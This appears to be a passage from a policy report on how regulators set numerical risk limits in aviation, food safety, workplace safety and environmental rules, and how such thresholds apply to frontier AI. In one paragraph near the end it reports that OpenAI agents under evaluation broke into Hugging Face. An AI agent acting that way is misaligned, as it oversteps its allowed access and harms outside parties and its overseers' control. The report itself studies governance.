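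$$\frac{1}{1{,}000{,}000} \times 10\% \div 100 = \frac{1}{1{,}000{,}000{,}000}$$

The first two inputs came from accident records, but the guidance describes the figure of 100 potentially catastrophic failures as arbitrary. If an aircraft had 1,000 of them, each just within the limit, system failures would cause ten times as many accidents as the regulators intended. Airliners fly something like 60 million hours a year worldwide, so even at the intended rate, system failures would cause about six serious accidents a year.

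British engineers had reasoned similarly when they developed automatic landing after the Second World War. Human pilots had about one fatal accident per million landings, and the engineers required the automatic system to be ten times safer.

Nobody can test an aircraft for a billion hours, which is about 114,000 years, so manufacturers estimate its failure rate from the failure rates of its parts. If two independent systems each fail once in 100,000 hours, the chance that both fail in the same hour is 1 in 10 billion. This calculation is wrong if the failures are not independent, as when one flooded compartment disables both systems.

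### One in a million

In 1958 Congress banned food additives that cause cancer in people or animals. Four years later it let farmers give cancer-causing drugs to livestock as long as inspectors could find no residue in the meat. As laboratories improved, they found smaller traces, so the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had to decide how small a trace counted as none.

Nathan Mantel and Ray Bryan of the National Cancer Institute suggested in 1961 that a lifetime cancer risk of 1 in 100 million could count as virtually safe. The FDA proposed that figure in 1973. After objections that it was impractical, the agency adopted 1 in a million in 1977. Lawsuits delayed the final rule until 1987, but it kept the 1 in a million limit. When the toxicologist Kathryn Kelly traced the limit's history in 1991, Mantel told her that the original 1 in 100 million had been pulled out of a hat.

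A simplified example shows why laboratories' ability to detect small doses mattered. Suppose 10% of rats get tumours on 1 milligram of a drug per kilogram of body weight a day. If risk falls in proportion to dose, a dose of 0.00001 milligrams per kilogram carries a risk of 1 in a million. A limit of 1 in 100 million would require a dose 100 times smaller, which a laboratory might be unable to detect. It is almost impossible to check whether risk does fall in proportion to dose, because it would take millions of rats to see a risk of 1 in a million.

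The convention spread. In 1990 the Environmental Protection Agency accepted lifetime cancer risks between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in a million at polluted sites, with 1 in a million as the starting point. The same year, Congress wrote 1 in a million into the Clean Air Act as the level above which the agency must consider further limits on toxic emissions.

### The Benzene ruling

In 1978 the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) cut the workplace limit for benzene, which causes leukaemia, from 10 parts per million in air to 1. OSHA's policy was to set limits for carcinogens at the lowest level industry could feasibly meet. Oil companies sued, and in 1980 the Supreme Court struck the rule down by five votes to four.

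Justice John Paul Stevens, writing for four of the five justices in the majority, held that OSHA first had to show a significant risk, because a safe workplace need not be free of risk. In his examples, a one-in-a-billion chance of dying of cancer from a drink of chlorinated water was plainly not significant, but a reasonable person might well consider a one-in-a-thousand chance of dying from breathing petrol vapour significant. Stevens said the requirement was not a "mathematical straitjacket", but OSHA has since treated 1 in 1,000 over a 45-year working life as a benchmark for significance.

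OSHA issued the limit of 1 part per million again in 1987, this time with risk estimates. It calculated that exposure to benzene over a working life would cause 95 extra leukaemia deaths per 1,000 workers at the old limit and 10 at the new one. The new limit still left a risk ten times the benchmark, because OSHA judged that industry could not feasibly go lower. Having to justify the rule better improved the evidence for it, but workers spent seven more years under the old limit.

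### The same fraction can mean different risks

Britain's "one in a million" is a risk per year and the FDA's is a risk per lifetime, so the FDA's is about 70 times stricter. Likewise, the "one in a thousand" used for workplaces is a yearly risk in Britain and a lifetime risk in the United States.

| Limit or goal | As officials state it | Approximate risk per year |
|---|---|---|
| Britain, workers | 1 in 1,000 a year | 1 in 1,000 |
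| Britain, public | 1 in 10,000 a year | 1 in 10,000 |
| OSHA benchmark | 1 in 1,000 over 45 years of work | 1 in 45,000 |
| Aviation, all system failures, for someone who flies 50 hours a year | 1 in 10 million per flight hour | 1 in 200,000 |
| NRC, cancer | 0.1% of cancer risk | 1 in 500,000 |
| Britain, broadly acceptable | 1 in a million a year | 1 in 1 million |
| NRC, early death | 0.1% of accident risk | 1 in 2 million |
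| FDA, cancer | 1 in a million over a lifetime | 1 in 70 million |

The aviation row assumes that a serious accident kills everyone on board. The levels also serve different purposes. Britain's 1 in 10,000 is the highest risk a plant may impose, while the FDA's figure marks a risk small enough to disregard. Even so, the levels vary too much to support the idea that societies have a single level of acceptable risk for regulators to discover.

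### What made numbers possible

Behrens and Özcan's *Establishing AI Risk Thresholds*, which compares nuclear power, aviation, food and medicines, finds that government agencies commonly define the acceptable level of risk and companies must prove they meet it. The four cases in this section mostly fit that pattern. Congress and Parliament had delegated the decision to specialist agencies, which did not have to win a vote on each number. HSE's parent commission could not even instruct it on a particular licence.

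The agencies also dealt with few companies, at least in nuclear power and aircraft manufacturing. Britain had about 35 power reactors in 1992, few enough for inspectors to ask the owner of each one for a written safety case, which nobody could demand of every driver. Chemicals and food have many more producers, but agencies can judge one substance at a time.

Officials could also estimate failure rates, though the estimates were less reliable than they appeared. Pumps, valves and aircraft parts fail often enough for analysts to count the failures. Reactor meltdowns are rare, so analysts calculate their probability from the failure rates of the parts. They extrapolate cancer risks at very low doses from animal studies.

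Good measurement alone doesn't lead to a numerical risk limit, because road deaths are measured better than any of these risks and speed limits have no such limit. The duty to give reasons seems to matter more. HSE had to respond to Layfield, the NRC had to respond to a presidential commission, and OSHA had to respond to the Supreme Court. The average Iowan's risk of dying on the road is about 1 in 12,000 a year, just under Britain's limit for people who live near a hazardous plant. The owner of a plant that dangerous would have to show that the cost of any further precaution was grossly disproportionate to its benefit. Iowa's legislators did not have to give anyone a similar justification when they raised the speed limit.

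### Whether the numbers change anything

Critics can object that the limits mostly describe what industry was already doing, and the record largely supports them. HSE itself estimated that most people near a British nuclear station ran a risk of about 1 in a million a year, one hundredth of the limit. Aviation's target required new aircraft to be no less safe than old ones. The FDA loosened its figure a hundredfold when the stricter one proved impractical. The NRC tested its goals for two years by comparing them with past decisions and found that the goals would generally have led to the same decisions, although it notes that this depended on how its staff applied them and handled uncertainty.

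The American goals are not legally binding either. Behrens and Özcan write that the NRC requires operators to show a core-damage risk below 1 in 10,000 a year. But the NRC left that number out of the objectives in its 1986 statement, and said the goals were neither a substitute for regulations nor the sole basis for licensing.

Defenders can reply that a number affects decisions without being law. Travers (2001), in *Modified Reactor Safety Goal Policy Statement*, told the NRC's commissioners that the goals had influenced its guidelines for deciding when to require improvements at existing plants. That influence can favour industry by limiting what the regulator may ask for, as the Benzene ruling limited OSHA. The 1983 version of the policy statement said that staff should do no further cost-benefit analysis once a plant met all the objectives.

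A limit that most companies already meet can still force the worst ones to improve. For the most serious risks, HSE requires employers to meet the basic standard "even if to do so would put the employer out of business". I think the objection is right about where the numbers came from, but the duties attached to them matter more than it implies. In Britain most of the pressure comes from ALARP, which still applies after a plant has met the limit. The 1 in 10,000 limit only prevents employers from using cost to justify a risk above it.

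A limit also fails to protect people if a company can avoid it by rating a danger as less severe than it is. Boeing's 737 MAX had software that could push the plane's nose down based on a single faulty sensor. Boeing rated a malfunction in normal flight as "major" instead of "catastrophic" because it assumed that pilots would correct the problem within seconds. The limit for a major failure is about 1 in 100,000 per flight hour, 10,000 times looser than the one-in-a-billion limit for a catastrophic failure. Two of the planes crashed, in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people.

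## What moves regulators' decisions

Regulators make most risk decisions without a numerical threshold such as one in a million. Officials at the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) judged pesticides crop by crop, asbestos product by product and toxic waste dumps site by site, and they published enough of their reasoning for economists to check it. EPA usually weighed lives against costs, but the price it implicitly put on preventing a cancer case ranged from $60,000 to nearly $200 million, depending on who was at risk and what the law and the courts required. Organised groups also influenced EPA's decisions.

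### Who pays, who gains and who notices

The American political scientist James Q. Wilson argued in *The Politics of Regulation* (1980) that the politics of a rule depends on how its costs and benefits are spread. People organise when each of them has a lot to gain or lose, but mostly don't when each has only a few dollars at stake.

| | A few people gain a lot | Many people gain a little |
|---|---|---|
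| A few people pay a lot | Interest-group politics: two organised sides fight | Entrepreneurial politics: organised losers face a scattered public |
| Many people pay a little | Client politics: organised winners face little opposition | Majoritarian politics: general opinion decides |

A pesticide ban costs growers and manufacturers a lot and slightly lowers the risk to everyone who eats. Wilson expected such rules to pass only when an activist or a scandal roused the public. Raising a speed limit is closer to majoritarian politics, which fits the regressions that linked states' speed limits to ideology and geography.

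Thomas Birkland, another political scientist, studied what he called focusing events, which are sudden, rare, harmful events that the public and officials learn about at the same time. An industry may keep a danger off the agenda for years, but after such an event its opponents can point to victims.

Legislators delegate technical questions to agencies to use the agencies' expertise, and often to avoid blame for the answers. If delegation takes these decisions out of politics, we would expect an agency's choices to depend on the evidence and the law, not on who runs or lobbies it.

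### Pesticides, crop by crop

American pesticide law requires EPA to prevent unreasonable risks, taking account of economic costs and benefits. Between 1975 and 1989 the agency finished reviewing 19 cancer-causing pesticides used on food. Cropper, Evans and colleagues (1992), in *The Determinants of Pesticide Regulation*, counted each pesticide on each crop as one decision, for a total of 245, of which 96 were bans.

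They used a probit model, a kind of regression for yes-or-no outcomes. The model scores each decision by adding up the health risks, the growers' losses and whether interest groups commented, each multiplied by a weight, and converts the score into a probability of a ban. The weights are the ones that best fit EPA's actual decisions.

Resources for the Future's *An Analysis of EPA Pesticide Regulation*, the research team's summary of its own study, reports that an extra $1 million in growers' first-year losses lowered the chance of a ban by about one percentage point, while evidence that a pesticide harmed reproduction raised it by about 15. Comments from environmental groups raised the chance by 49 points. Comments from growers' organisations lowered it by 27 points, and comments from academics, who seem mostly to have sided with the growers, lowered it by 19.

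The weights also give the price that EPA implicitly put on a cancer case. In the fullest version of the model, one extra case per million pesticide applicators, each exposed for a 35-year working life, adds 0.00067 to the score. Each $1 million of growers' losses subtracts 0.066. If 10,000 people apply the pesticide, then

$$\frac{10{,}000}{1{,}000{,}000} \div 35 \approx 0.000286 \text{ cases a year} \qquad \frac{0.00067}{0.000286} \div 0.066 \approx 35.5$$

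or about $35 million per case in 1986 dollars. The same calculation for people who ate the food gives $60,000.

Neither figure is precise. The standard error on the $35 million is almost $20 million, and the number of applicators, 10,000, is an assumption. If there were 20,000, the price would be half as high. EPA also used cautious estimates of cancer risk, so its rules probably prevented fewer cases than it calculated, at a higher cost per case.

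The gap between applicators and consumers is too large for these errors to explain. Officials may have cared more about people who each faced a large risk, since the typical applicator's lifetime risk was about 1 in 100,000 and the typical consumer's about 1 in 40 million. They may also have distrusted the food estimates, which assumed that every crop carried the maximum legal residue. Using this method, EPA calculated that macadamia nuts sprayed with the fungicide benomyl caused 200 cancers a year, as Van Houtven and Cropper (1996) note in *When is a Life Too Costly to Save?*, but it banned none of benomyl's 26 uses on food.

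EPA banned every use that gave applicators a lifetime cancer risk above about 1 in 100, but no level of risk was low enough to guarantee approval. The agency banned the fungicide captan on 44 fruits and vegetables, despite tiny risks, because growers would lose almost nothing. Some risk analysts believed that EPA always banned a substance above one level of risk and always allowed it below another, but adding these thresholds to the model did not improve it significantly.

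The 49-point figure probably overstates the influence of environmental groups. These groups commented more often when a pesticide endangered marine life and when EPA had already proposed a ban, so the figure partly reflects bans that were likely anyway. Manufacturers commented on almost every decision, so there is no way to estimate their influence.

The head of the agency seems to have mattered too. In 1982, under Anne Burford, a Reagan appointee whom environmentalists distrusted, EPA decided on 75 uses and banned seven. It banned 89 of the 170 it decided in other years. No environmental group commented on any of the 75, possibly because none expected a sympathetic hearing, while growers submitted half of all their comments during Burford's tenure. Her tenure had no statistically significant effect in the model once risks, losses and comments were held constant. But if her appointment discouraged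 environmental groups from commenting, holding comments constant hides some of her influence.

EPA's final decisions often differed from its proposals. EPA dropped at least 45 proposed bans and added at least 25 that it had not proposed. The agency received both new evidence and lobbying during the comment period, so the totals alone can't separate their effects.

### What a cancer case was worth

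Van Houtven and Cropper applied the same approach to asbestos and toxic air pollutants. In 1989 EPA banned asbestos in 27 of the 39 products it had considered. It estimated that replacing asbestos in one type of drum brake lining would prevent 136 cancers at about $100,000 each. It let chemical plants keep using asbestos diaphragms to make chlorine, where each cancer prevented would have cost $10.8 billion.

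| EPA decisions | What the law said about costs | Implied price per cancer case avoided (1989 dollars) |
|---|---|---|
| Asbestos products | Weigh them | $49 million |
| Pesticides, risk to applicators | Weigh them | $52 million |
| Air pollutants before 1987 | Ignore them | $16 million |
| Air pollutants after 1987 | Ignore them until the risk is acceptable | $194 million |

The asbestos figure is about $127 million in 2025 prices, nine times the Department of Transportation's value of a statistical life (VSL). Studies of wages in dangerous jobs at the time suggested a VSL of about $5 million.

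The most surprising case is air pollution, where EPA considered costs before 1987 even though the Clean Air Act required an "ample margin of safety" and did not allow it to. The agency even valued avoiding a cancer case at less than it did under laws that required it to weigh costs. An environmental group then sued, and a federal appeals court ruled that EPA could consider costs only once the risk was acceptable. Afterwards, costs had no detectable effect on EPA's decisions where the most exposed person's lifetime cancer risk was above 1 in 10,000. Below that level, EPA still valued avoiding a cancer case at about $15 million. Van Houtven and Cropper tested for a shift before the ruling and found no sign of one.

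A different court pushed the other way in 1991, overturning EPA's 1989 asbestos ban because the agency had given costs too little weight, ignored the decades that asbestos cancers take to appear, and treated the substitutes as harmless. Congress rewrote the chemicals law in 2016 through the Lautenberg Act. Under the new law, EPA banned the main remaining type of asbestos in March 2024, including in chlorine plants. Few of those plants still used it by then, so the ban cost much less than it would have in 1989.

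A model using only costs and benefits predicts at least 85% of the decisions in each of the three groups, though guessing that EPA would allow every pesticide would have been right 61% of the time. The model still avoids nearly two-thirds of the errors that guess would make, which is strong evidence that the agency paid attention to its own analysis.

### Voters near waste dumps

Congress created the Superfund programme in 1980 to clean up hazardous waste sites, after families at Love Canal in New York State found that their neighbourhood stood on a chemical dump. In *Are Risk Regulators Rational?*, Viscusi and Hamilton (1999) studied 130 sites and found that political variables and biases in risk perception largely explained how much risk the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) was willing to leave behind. EPA officials showed signs of anchoring (staying close to an initial figure) and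 of the availability heuristic (judging a danger by how easily examples come to mind). They also treated risks to people who might one day move near a site the same as risks to people who already lived there.

According to Price Fishback, an economist who reviewed Hamilton and Viscusi's book on Superfund for the Independent Institute, EPA gave more attention to areas with higher voter turnout, strong environmental groups or members of Congress with pro-environment voting records. Viscusi and Hamilton also used quantile regression to estimate political effects separately for efficient and inefficient clean-ups, and found that politics mattered most for those that cost the most per cancer prevented.

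Some Superfund clean-ups were very expensive. The *Wilson Quarterly*'s *Superfund Waste* summarises an analysis in which Hamilton and Viscusi estimated that cleaning up 150 sites would cost $2.2 billion and avert 731 cancers, or about $3 million each. But the cost per cancer averted was above $100 million at 101 of the 145 sites where they could calculate it. Those 101 sites would avert at most 22 cancers even if they took the whole $2.2 billion, so almost all the benefit came from the rest. James Q. Wilson's theory of client politics would predict such spending, because neighbours gain from a thorough clean-up and other people pay most of the bill. Fishback notes that house prices near sites in Grand Rapids, Michigan, implied a value of a statistical life of only about $5 million.

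The law caused part of the waste. Fishback imagines two sites that would each cost $200 million to clean up. At the first, 1,000 people each face a 1-in-1,000 chance of cancer. At the second, 40,000 people each face a 1-in-10,000 chance. Cleaning up the first would prevent one cancer and cleaning up the second would prevent four, but the law required EPA to give priority to the first because its individual risk was higher.

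Katherine Probst, an expert on Superfund, objected in *The Superfund Debate*, published in Issues in Science and Technology, that this is a disagreement about values. Groundwater pollution often reaches only a few households, and a rule based on total cases would leave them with polluted water. Contractualists would recognise the complaint. Probst also pointed out that the analysis included only cancers, while the main danger at many mining sites is lead, which damages the nervous system. The worry about future residents is also realistic, since Love Canal's houses stood on former industrial land. But in 1995 EPA began to tie clean-ups to the likely future use of the land, which made them cheaper.

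Other economists who studied Superfund found more balancing. Resources for the Future's *Cleanup Decisions Under Superfund* covers 110 sites where EPA weighed costs and benefits as far as the law allowed. Gupta, Van Houtven and Cropper found that the agency preferred permanent remedies, such as burning contaminated soil, but at larger sites would pay only up to about $40 million extra for them. They found little evidence that a neighbourhood's social and economic make-up affected this choice. The results are compatible, because poor residents can still vote in large numbers, and politics may affect how clean a site must be more than how EPA cleans it. But turnout may stand in for something else, such as residents knowing more about the site and pressing EPA with better evidence.

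### The spread across programmes

An agency can be fairly consistent within one programme while the government as a whole is not. *Five-hundred life-saving interventions and their cost-effectiveness* (Tengs et al., 1995) collected published estimates for 587 ways of preventing early deaths and converted them to a net cost per year of life saved. Some measures saved money, while others cost more than $10 billion per year of life. In 1993 dollars, the median was $19,000 for medical measures, $48,000 for preventing injuries and $2.8 million for controlling toxic substances. In a later paper, Tengs and John Graham estimated that moving money to the most cost-effective measures could save 60,000 more American lives a year.

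The economist Frank Ackerman and the law professor Lisa Heinzerling objected that governments had never adopted most of the environmental measures in the dataset. Money that nobody spent cannot be redirected, so the 60,000 figure is far too high. The unadopted measures even suggest that officials rejected many proposals that were poor value for money.

Tengs and colleagues also discounted future years of life at 5% a year, so a year of life saved 25 years from now counts as only 0.3 of a year. This makes measures that prevent cancer decades later look less cost-effective. Removing the discount for a 25-year delay would cut the $2.8 million to roughly $830,000, still about 17 times the median for injuries. The spread is therefore probably real but smaller than in the headline figures. Cost estimates also don't show why governments chose as they did, so this dataset is weaker evidence about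 politics than the studies of EPA's decisions.

### Review by the White House

Since 1981, American presidents have required agencies to send major rules, with an analysis of their costs and benefits, to a White House office before issuing them. This review could make risk decisions more consistent across programmes. Its effect is hard to measure, because agencies that expect objections may soften a rule before they submit it.

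In a 2015 study, the political scientists Simon Haeder and Susan Webb Yackee examined more than 1,500 rules that went through the review. Rules were more likely to change when interest groups lobbied the reviewers. This was also true when only business groups lobbied, but not when only public interest groups did. Lobbyists may bring useful information, and a changed rule can be a better one, but a purely analytical review would not respond so differently to the two sides.

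The review also changes with the president. In January 2025 Donald Trump ordered agencies to identify ten existing rules for repeal for every new one and to cut the total cost of rules. The order sets no equivalent target for the lives that rules save. Politicians can also reduce the independence they have given an agency. In February 2025 Trump extended White House review to independent commissions such as the NRC, which had chosen its safety goals without that review.

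### Disasters and attention

The size of a risk poorly explains when governments begin to regulate it. The United States created the EPA and several other safety agencies in the early 1970s, after death rates from accidents at home and at work had been falling for decades (Viscusi 2006, *Regulation of Health, Safety, and Environmental Risks*). Viscusi attributes support for the new rules partly to rising wealth, which made people willing to pay more for safety.

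Disasters help explain when some laws pass. Congress had been deadlocked since 1975 over who should pay for oil spills. In March 1989 the tanker *Exxon Valdez* spilled about 11 million gallons of oil off Alaska, and Congress passed a law in August 1990. Birkland found that a disaster alone is not enough to make Congress act. Earthquakes prompted more action in Congress than hurricanes, partly because scientists and engineers had organised around earthquakes and had proposals ready. We can't tell from his cases how many of these laws would have passed later anyway.

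Attention can also push regulation past what the danger justifies. Traces of benzene turned up in Perrier water in 1990, and the brand never regained its market share, although the risk was tiny. Viscusi adds that lawsuits have driven regulation. American asbestos rules were lax until a wave of litigation, then became so strict that some observers thought they went too far. Sunstein and Zeckhauser (2009), in *Overreaction to Fearsome Risks*, point out that availability, or how easily examples come to mind, can also lead to inaction. A danger with no vivid example may get too little protection.

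### What predicts the outcome

Taken together, the studies suggest that analysis matters most when an agency chooses among options within one programme. Politics and law have more say over whether the programme exists and how much it will pay to save a life. Six conditions help to predict which will dominate:

- The risk can be measured. EPA was less likely to ban a pesticide when it had no estimate of the cancer risk from eating it, whatever the true danger.
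- The costs are spread out. Growers' organisations were more likely to comment when a ban would cost them more, and large losses made a ban less likely.
- An agency must give reasons. EPA had to publish its analysis of each pesticide, and costs and benefits predicted 86% of its decisions. Iowa's legislators had no such duty, and the official estimate for their speed limit law left out deaths. The two cases differ in many other ways, so this is weaker evidence than the rest.
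- Courts can review the decision. One ruling raised EPA's implicit price per cancer case about twelvefold, and another overturned a ban because it cost too much. Judges enforce whatever balance the law sets, so court review doesn't always favour analysis.
- There has been no recent disaster. The *Exxon Valdez* spill broke a 14-year deadlock, and the Ikebukuro crash probably hastened stricter rules for older drivers in Japan. A disaster makes action more likely, but not careful weighing of its costs.
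- Public attention is low or evenly divided. Comments from environmental groups were associated with a 49-point higher chance of a pesticide ban, and areas where more people voted got more of EPA's attention under Superfund.

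## AI risk thresholds and who has set them

No government has yet set a numerical limit on how much catastrophic risk a frontier AI model may add. Companies have set most existing thresholds, which nearly always describe what a model can do, not how likely it is to cause harm. California and New York have defined how many deaths count as a catastrophe, but not how likely one is allowed to be. At the EPA, analysis mattered most where officials could measure a risk and had to publish their reasons. AI developers can't yet measure their models' risks well, and their legal duty to give reasons is new and weak.

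### One cyberattack, three measures

Suppose that criminals try 10,000 times a year to lock up companies' data and demand a ransom. One attempt in ten succeeds, and each success costs $4 million, so the damage is $4 billion a year. A developer builds an AI model that would raise the success rate to 12%. That would add 200 successful attacks and $800 million in damage a year.

A risk threshold limits expected harm. For example, a developer might promise not to release any model that adds more than $500 million a year in expected damage. A capability threshold limits something easier to observe, such as whether the model can break into a simulated company network without help. Once a model can do that, the developer must add safeguards, and doesn't first have to estimate how many criminals would use the model or how much damage they would do.

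The $800 million is a marginal risk, meaning that it counts only what the model adds to a baseline, so the choice of baseline can decide whether the model stays within the threshold. If a rival's model has already raised the success rate to 11.5%, the new one adds only 50 attacks and $200 million, which is within the threshold. Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, warn that if companies may also include the models they expect from competitors in the baseline, each could behave recklessly partly because it expects the others to. They also recommend stating the increase in absolute terms, since a 5% rise in deaths from heart attacks would kill far more people than a 5% rise in deaths from shark attacks.

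### Principled but hard to apply

Koessler and colleagues at the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a research institute, think that risk thresholds are better in principle than capability thresholds. A capability threshold can catch a harmless model or miss a dangerous one. A limit in deaths or dollars applies equally to cyberattacks and biological weapons, so a company can spend its safety budget where it prevents the most harm. Setting the limit in advance also makes it harder for the company to decide that the risk is acceptable once a model is ready to sell.

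The risk is hard to estimate. There have been few incidents to learn from. Companies know what their models can do, while governments know more about criminals and terrorists, so neither has all the information. A company that wants to release a model can also pick favourable estimates and present them as science. Koessler and colleagues suggest asking different assessors about each step of an attack, which makes it harder for any one of them to skew the overall estimate.

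Whoever sets a limit also has to decide which hazards it covers. American regulators once allowed a risk of 30 in a million from each of three hazards of a rocket launch, then replaced these limits with a single limit of 100 in a million for all three. The total allowed risk rose only from 90 to 100 in a million, but anyone comparing 30 with 100 might think the rule had become much looser.

Koessler and colleagues recommend that, for now, companies define risk thresholds, use them to set capability thresholds, and base most decisions on the capability thresholds. They think regulators should eventually set the acceptable level of risk, because regulators have the most legitimate claim to decide it. Most regulators in other industries seem to have copied their numbers from each other, and few outside shipping derived them from cost-benefit analysis. Copying may not suit AI, because its benefits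 are hard to compare with those of a power station.

### Working back from expected harm

Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026), in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, tried to connect capability to harm for cyberattacks. They wanted a minimum standard that outsiders could check at every company. For each kind of attack, they calculate

$$\text{expected harm per year} = N \times P \times h$$

where $N$ is the number of attempts, $P$ the share that succeed and $h$ the damage from each success. They start from an estimate that cybercrime costs the world about $500 billion a year and divide it among ten kinds of attack. For ransomware attacks on large companies, they assume 50,000 attempts a year, half of them successful, at $4 million each. That makes $100 billion.

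Next they estimate what a model as capable as Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April 2026, would add if any customer could use it. They assume 10% more attempts. They put the success rate of those attempts at 60%, because the model completed six out of ten runs of a 32-step attack on a simulated company network:

$$50{,}000 \times 10\% \times 60\% \times \$4 \text{ million} = \$12 \text{ billion}$$

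The ten kinds of attack together come to $67.9 billion a year. As a limit they borrow $1 billion, the damage figure in California's AI law. To stay below it, a developer would have to cut criminals' effective access to the model to 1/67.9, or about 1.5%, of what public access would give them. The estimates for other ways of releasing the model are:

| Who can use the model | Extra expected damage per year |
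|---|---|
| Anyone, by downloading it | $135.8 billion |
| Any customer, online | $67.9 billion |
| Any customer, online, with safety filters | $39.3 billion |
| Vetted customers | $0.32 billion |
| The developer's own staff | Under $0.01 billion |

Anterola and colleagues say that most of the inputs are guesses, including the figures for how well vetting works. The $500 billion estimate could be anywhere from $100 billion to $1 trillion. A limit of $1 billion is 0.2% of the $500 billion estimate, so nobody could tell afterwards whether a model had exceeded it. California's figure also refers to a single incident, not to a year of small frauds.

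The estimate leaves out defenders' use of AI to find and fix weaknesses, which would reduce the damage. It also counts only new attempts. If existing criminals achieved the higher success rates too, the damage would rise by roughly another $97 billion.

The calculation doesn't settle where the threshold should go, either. By the same method, a model that failed every run of the simulated attack would still add $49.9 billion a year, about fifty times the limit, mostly through phishing and other simple crimes. A developer who applied the limit literally would therefore have kept much weaker models from the public. Anterola and colleagues instead set their lowest threshold at the point where a model first completes the simulated attack within a fixed computing budget. No model had done this before 2026, and they say the threshold would stand even if the dollar figures changed. For biological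 weapons, they found too little evidence to propose any threshold.

They had more success with AI that speeds up AI research, because the companies' own thresholds turn out to be similar. Anthropic's is a doubling of the pace of progress, measured over a year, and OpenAI's is a fivefold pace for "several months". If that means three months, each puts a company a year ahead of the previous trend:

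$$(2 - 1) \times 12 \text{ months} = (5 - 1) \times 3 \text{ months} = 12 \text{ months}$$

In the four and a half months up to Mythos Preview, Anthropic's models improved about 2.7 times as fast as the earlier trend on an index of benchmark scores. That rate was too slow to meet OpenAI's threshold, and it had not lasted long enough to meet Anthropic's.

### What the companies have promised

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies promised to set out thresholds at which severe risks, "unless adequately mitigated, would be deemed intolerable", and not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below those thresholds. Each company could choose its own thresholds and define them by capabilities, risk estimates, safeguards or other factors. Twelve companies had published frameworks by December 2025.

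The frameworks differ a good deal on cyberattacks. Anterola and colleagues compared the wording used by Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. Meta's wording is in its *Frontier AI Framework* (2025).

| Company and version | Cyber threshold | What rivals' behaviour changes |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, July 2026 | None | It won't commit alone to the safeguards it recommends for the industry |
| OpenAI, April 2025 | "High" if a model automates whole attacks on "reasonably hardened targets", or the discovery and use of important vulnerabilities | It may relax safeguards if a rival releases a comparable model without them |
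| Google, September 2025 | Enough help with high-impact attacks for "additional expected harm at severe scale" | It says its measures protect society only if others take similar ones |
| Meta, February 2025 | A model can break into a well-protected corporate network from start to finish | It counts only catastrophes that a model would "uniquely enable" |

Google's wording is the closest to a risk threshold, but Google doesn't say how much harm counts as severe. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) defines severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. None of the four companies states a probability.

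Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI's clause about rivals drew criticism when it appeared. The company may use the clause only if overall risk does not rise, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities*. It must also announce the change and keep its safeguards stronger than the rival's. Those conditions would slow a race to the bottom, but a company that only has to do better than its least careful competitor can still end up with weak safeguards.

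In May 2025, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) still contained a promise not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophe without measures to "keep risks below acceptable levels". The company dropped that promise in February 2026. It argues in its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) that if one developer paused and others did not, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace. Anthropic now promises to delay a highly capable model if it has a clear lead, or if it has strong evidence that all its leading competitors have contained the risk and it has not yet matched them. If it relies heavily on marginal risk to justify going ahead, its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, must approve the risk report.

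The old commitment was less firm than it looked. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a personal post about the change, points out that earlier versions already let Anthropic revise key commitments if other developers did not make similar ones.

Anthropic has also reworded thresholds as its models approached them. Until May 2026, one applied to models that could "significantly help" threat actors, such as moderately resourced teams with expert backing, make weapons that could kill far more people than past catastrophes did. In April, the company wrote that many models already met this threshold if it was read literally. A month later, it changed the threshold to cover models that could replace the scarce experts such a project needs. In July, it narrowed its threshold for automated AI research to exclude AI tools that only offset a slowdown elsewhere. Both changes may describe the real danger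 better, but outsiders can't easily tell whether a new definition is better or just looser when the company writing it also wants to release the model.

Thresholds have nonetheless affected what companies do. OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* sets a higher level, Critical, for models that could open up "unprecedented new pathways to severe harm". At that level, OpenAI must halt further development until it has specified adequate safeguards. On 7 August 2026, it concluded that its Astra model might have reached this level for cyberattacks. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the company then required its strictest security for work on Astra, monitored all use of the model with tools, and kept many projects paused until they met the new rules. Its largest planned training run was still on hold on 18 August.

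The threshold only partly explains why OpenAI cut back its computing. In July, OpenAI agents under evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and OpenAI immediately stopped some of its research computing, before it reached its conclusion about Astra. It continued smaller-scale training, and by November the public could use a later Astra model.

Anthropic, by contrast, had no cyber threshold when it finished Mythos Preview, but still limited the model to selected organisations because of its hacking ability. A company can be cautious without a threshold, but outsiders then have no commitment they can hold it to.

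SaferAI, a non-profit organisation, scored the twelve frameworks against 65 criteria drawn from aviation, nuclear power and other dangerous industries. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) reports overall scores from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. A company that adopted the best practice of its peers on every criterion would have scored only 54%. Every company scored below 25% on stating a risk tolerance, often because it used words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without saying how to measure them. The scores cover companies' written frameworks rather than their conduct, and SaferAI researchers had helped to design the standard. The assessment predates Anthropic's 2026 rewrite of its framework.

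### What experts think of companies setting the level

In autumn 2024, researchers from GovAI, the OECD and the University of Oxford asked 379 AI experts about thresholds, and 166 answered at least part of the survey (Schuett, Choi and colleagues, 2025, *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems*). The researchers scored agreement with each statement from −2 to 2. The proposal that companies alone should set thresholds scored −1.43, the lowest of all 98 statements. Letting companies set them for now and governments later scored −1.03, and letting governments alone set them scored −0.42. Among the options for who should set thresholds, panels of stakeholders had the most support. The statement that outsiders should be able to verify thresholds had the highest score, 1.56.

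The survey also offered these experts four ways to justify a risk threshold. They favoured cost-benefit analysis most and people's preferences least, so they leaned towards ethical analysis over stated or revealed risk tolerance.

People from companies were less supportive than others of basing capability thresholds on risk thresholds (average scores of −0.08 and 0.70). The pattern of the averages suggests that this comparison included only about a dozen company respondents. Schuett and colleagues also acknowledge that the survey may have implied that thresholds are desirable, because it had no direct question about whether they are appropriate.

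### What the laws require

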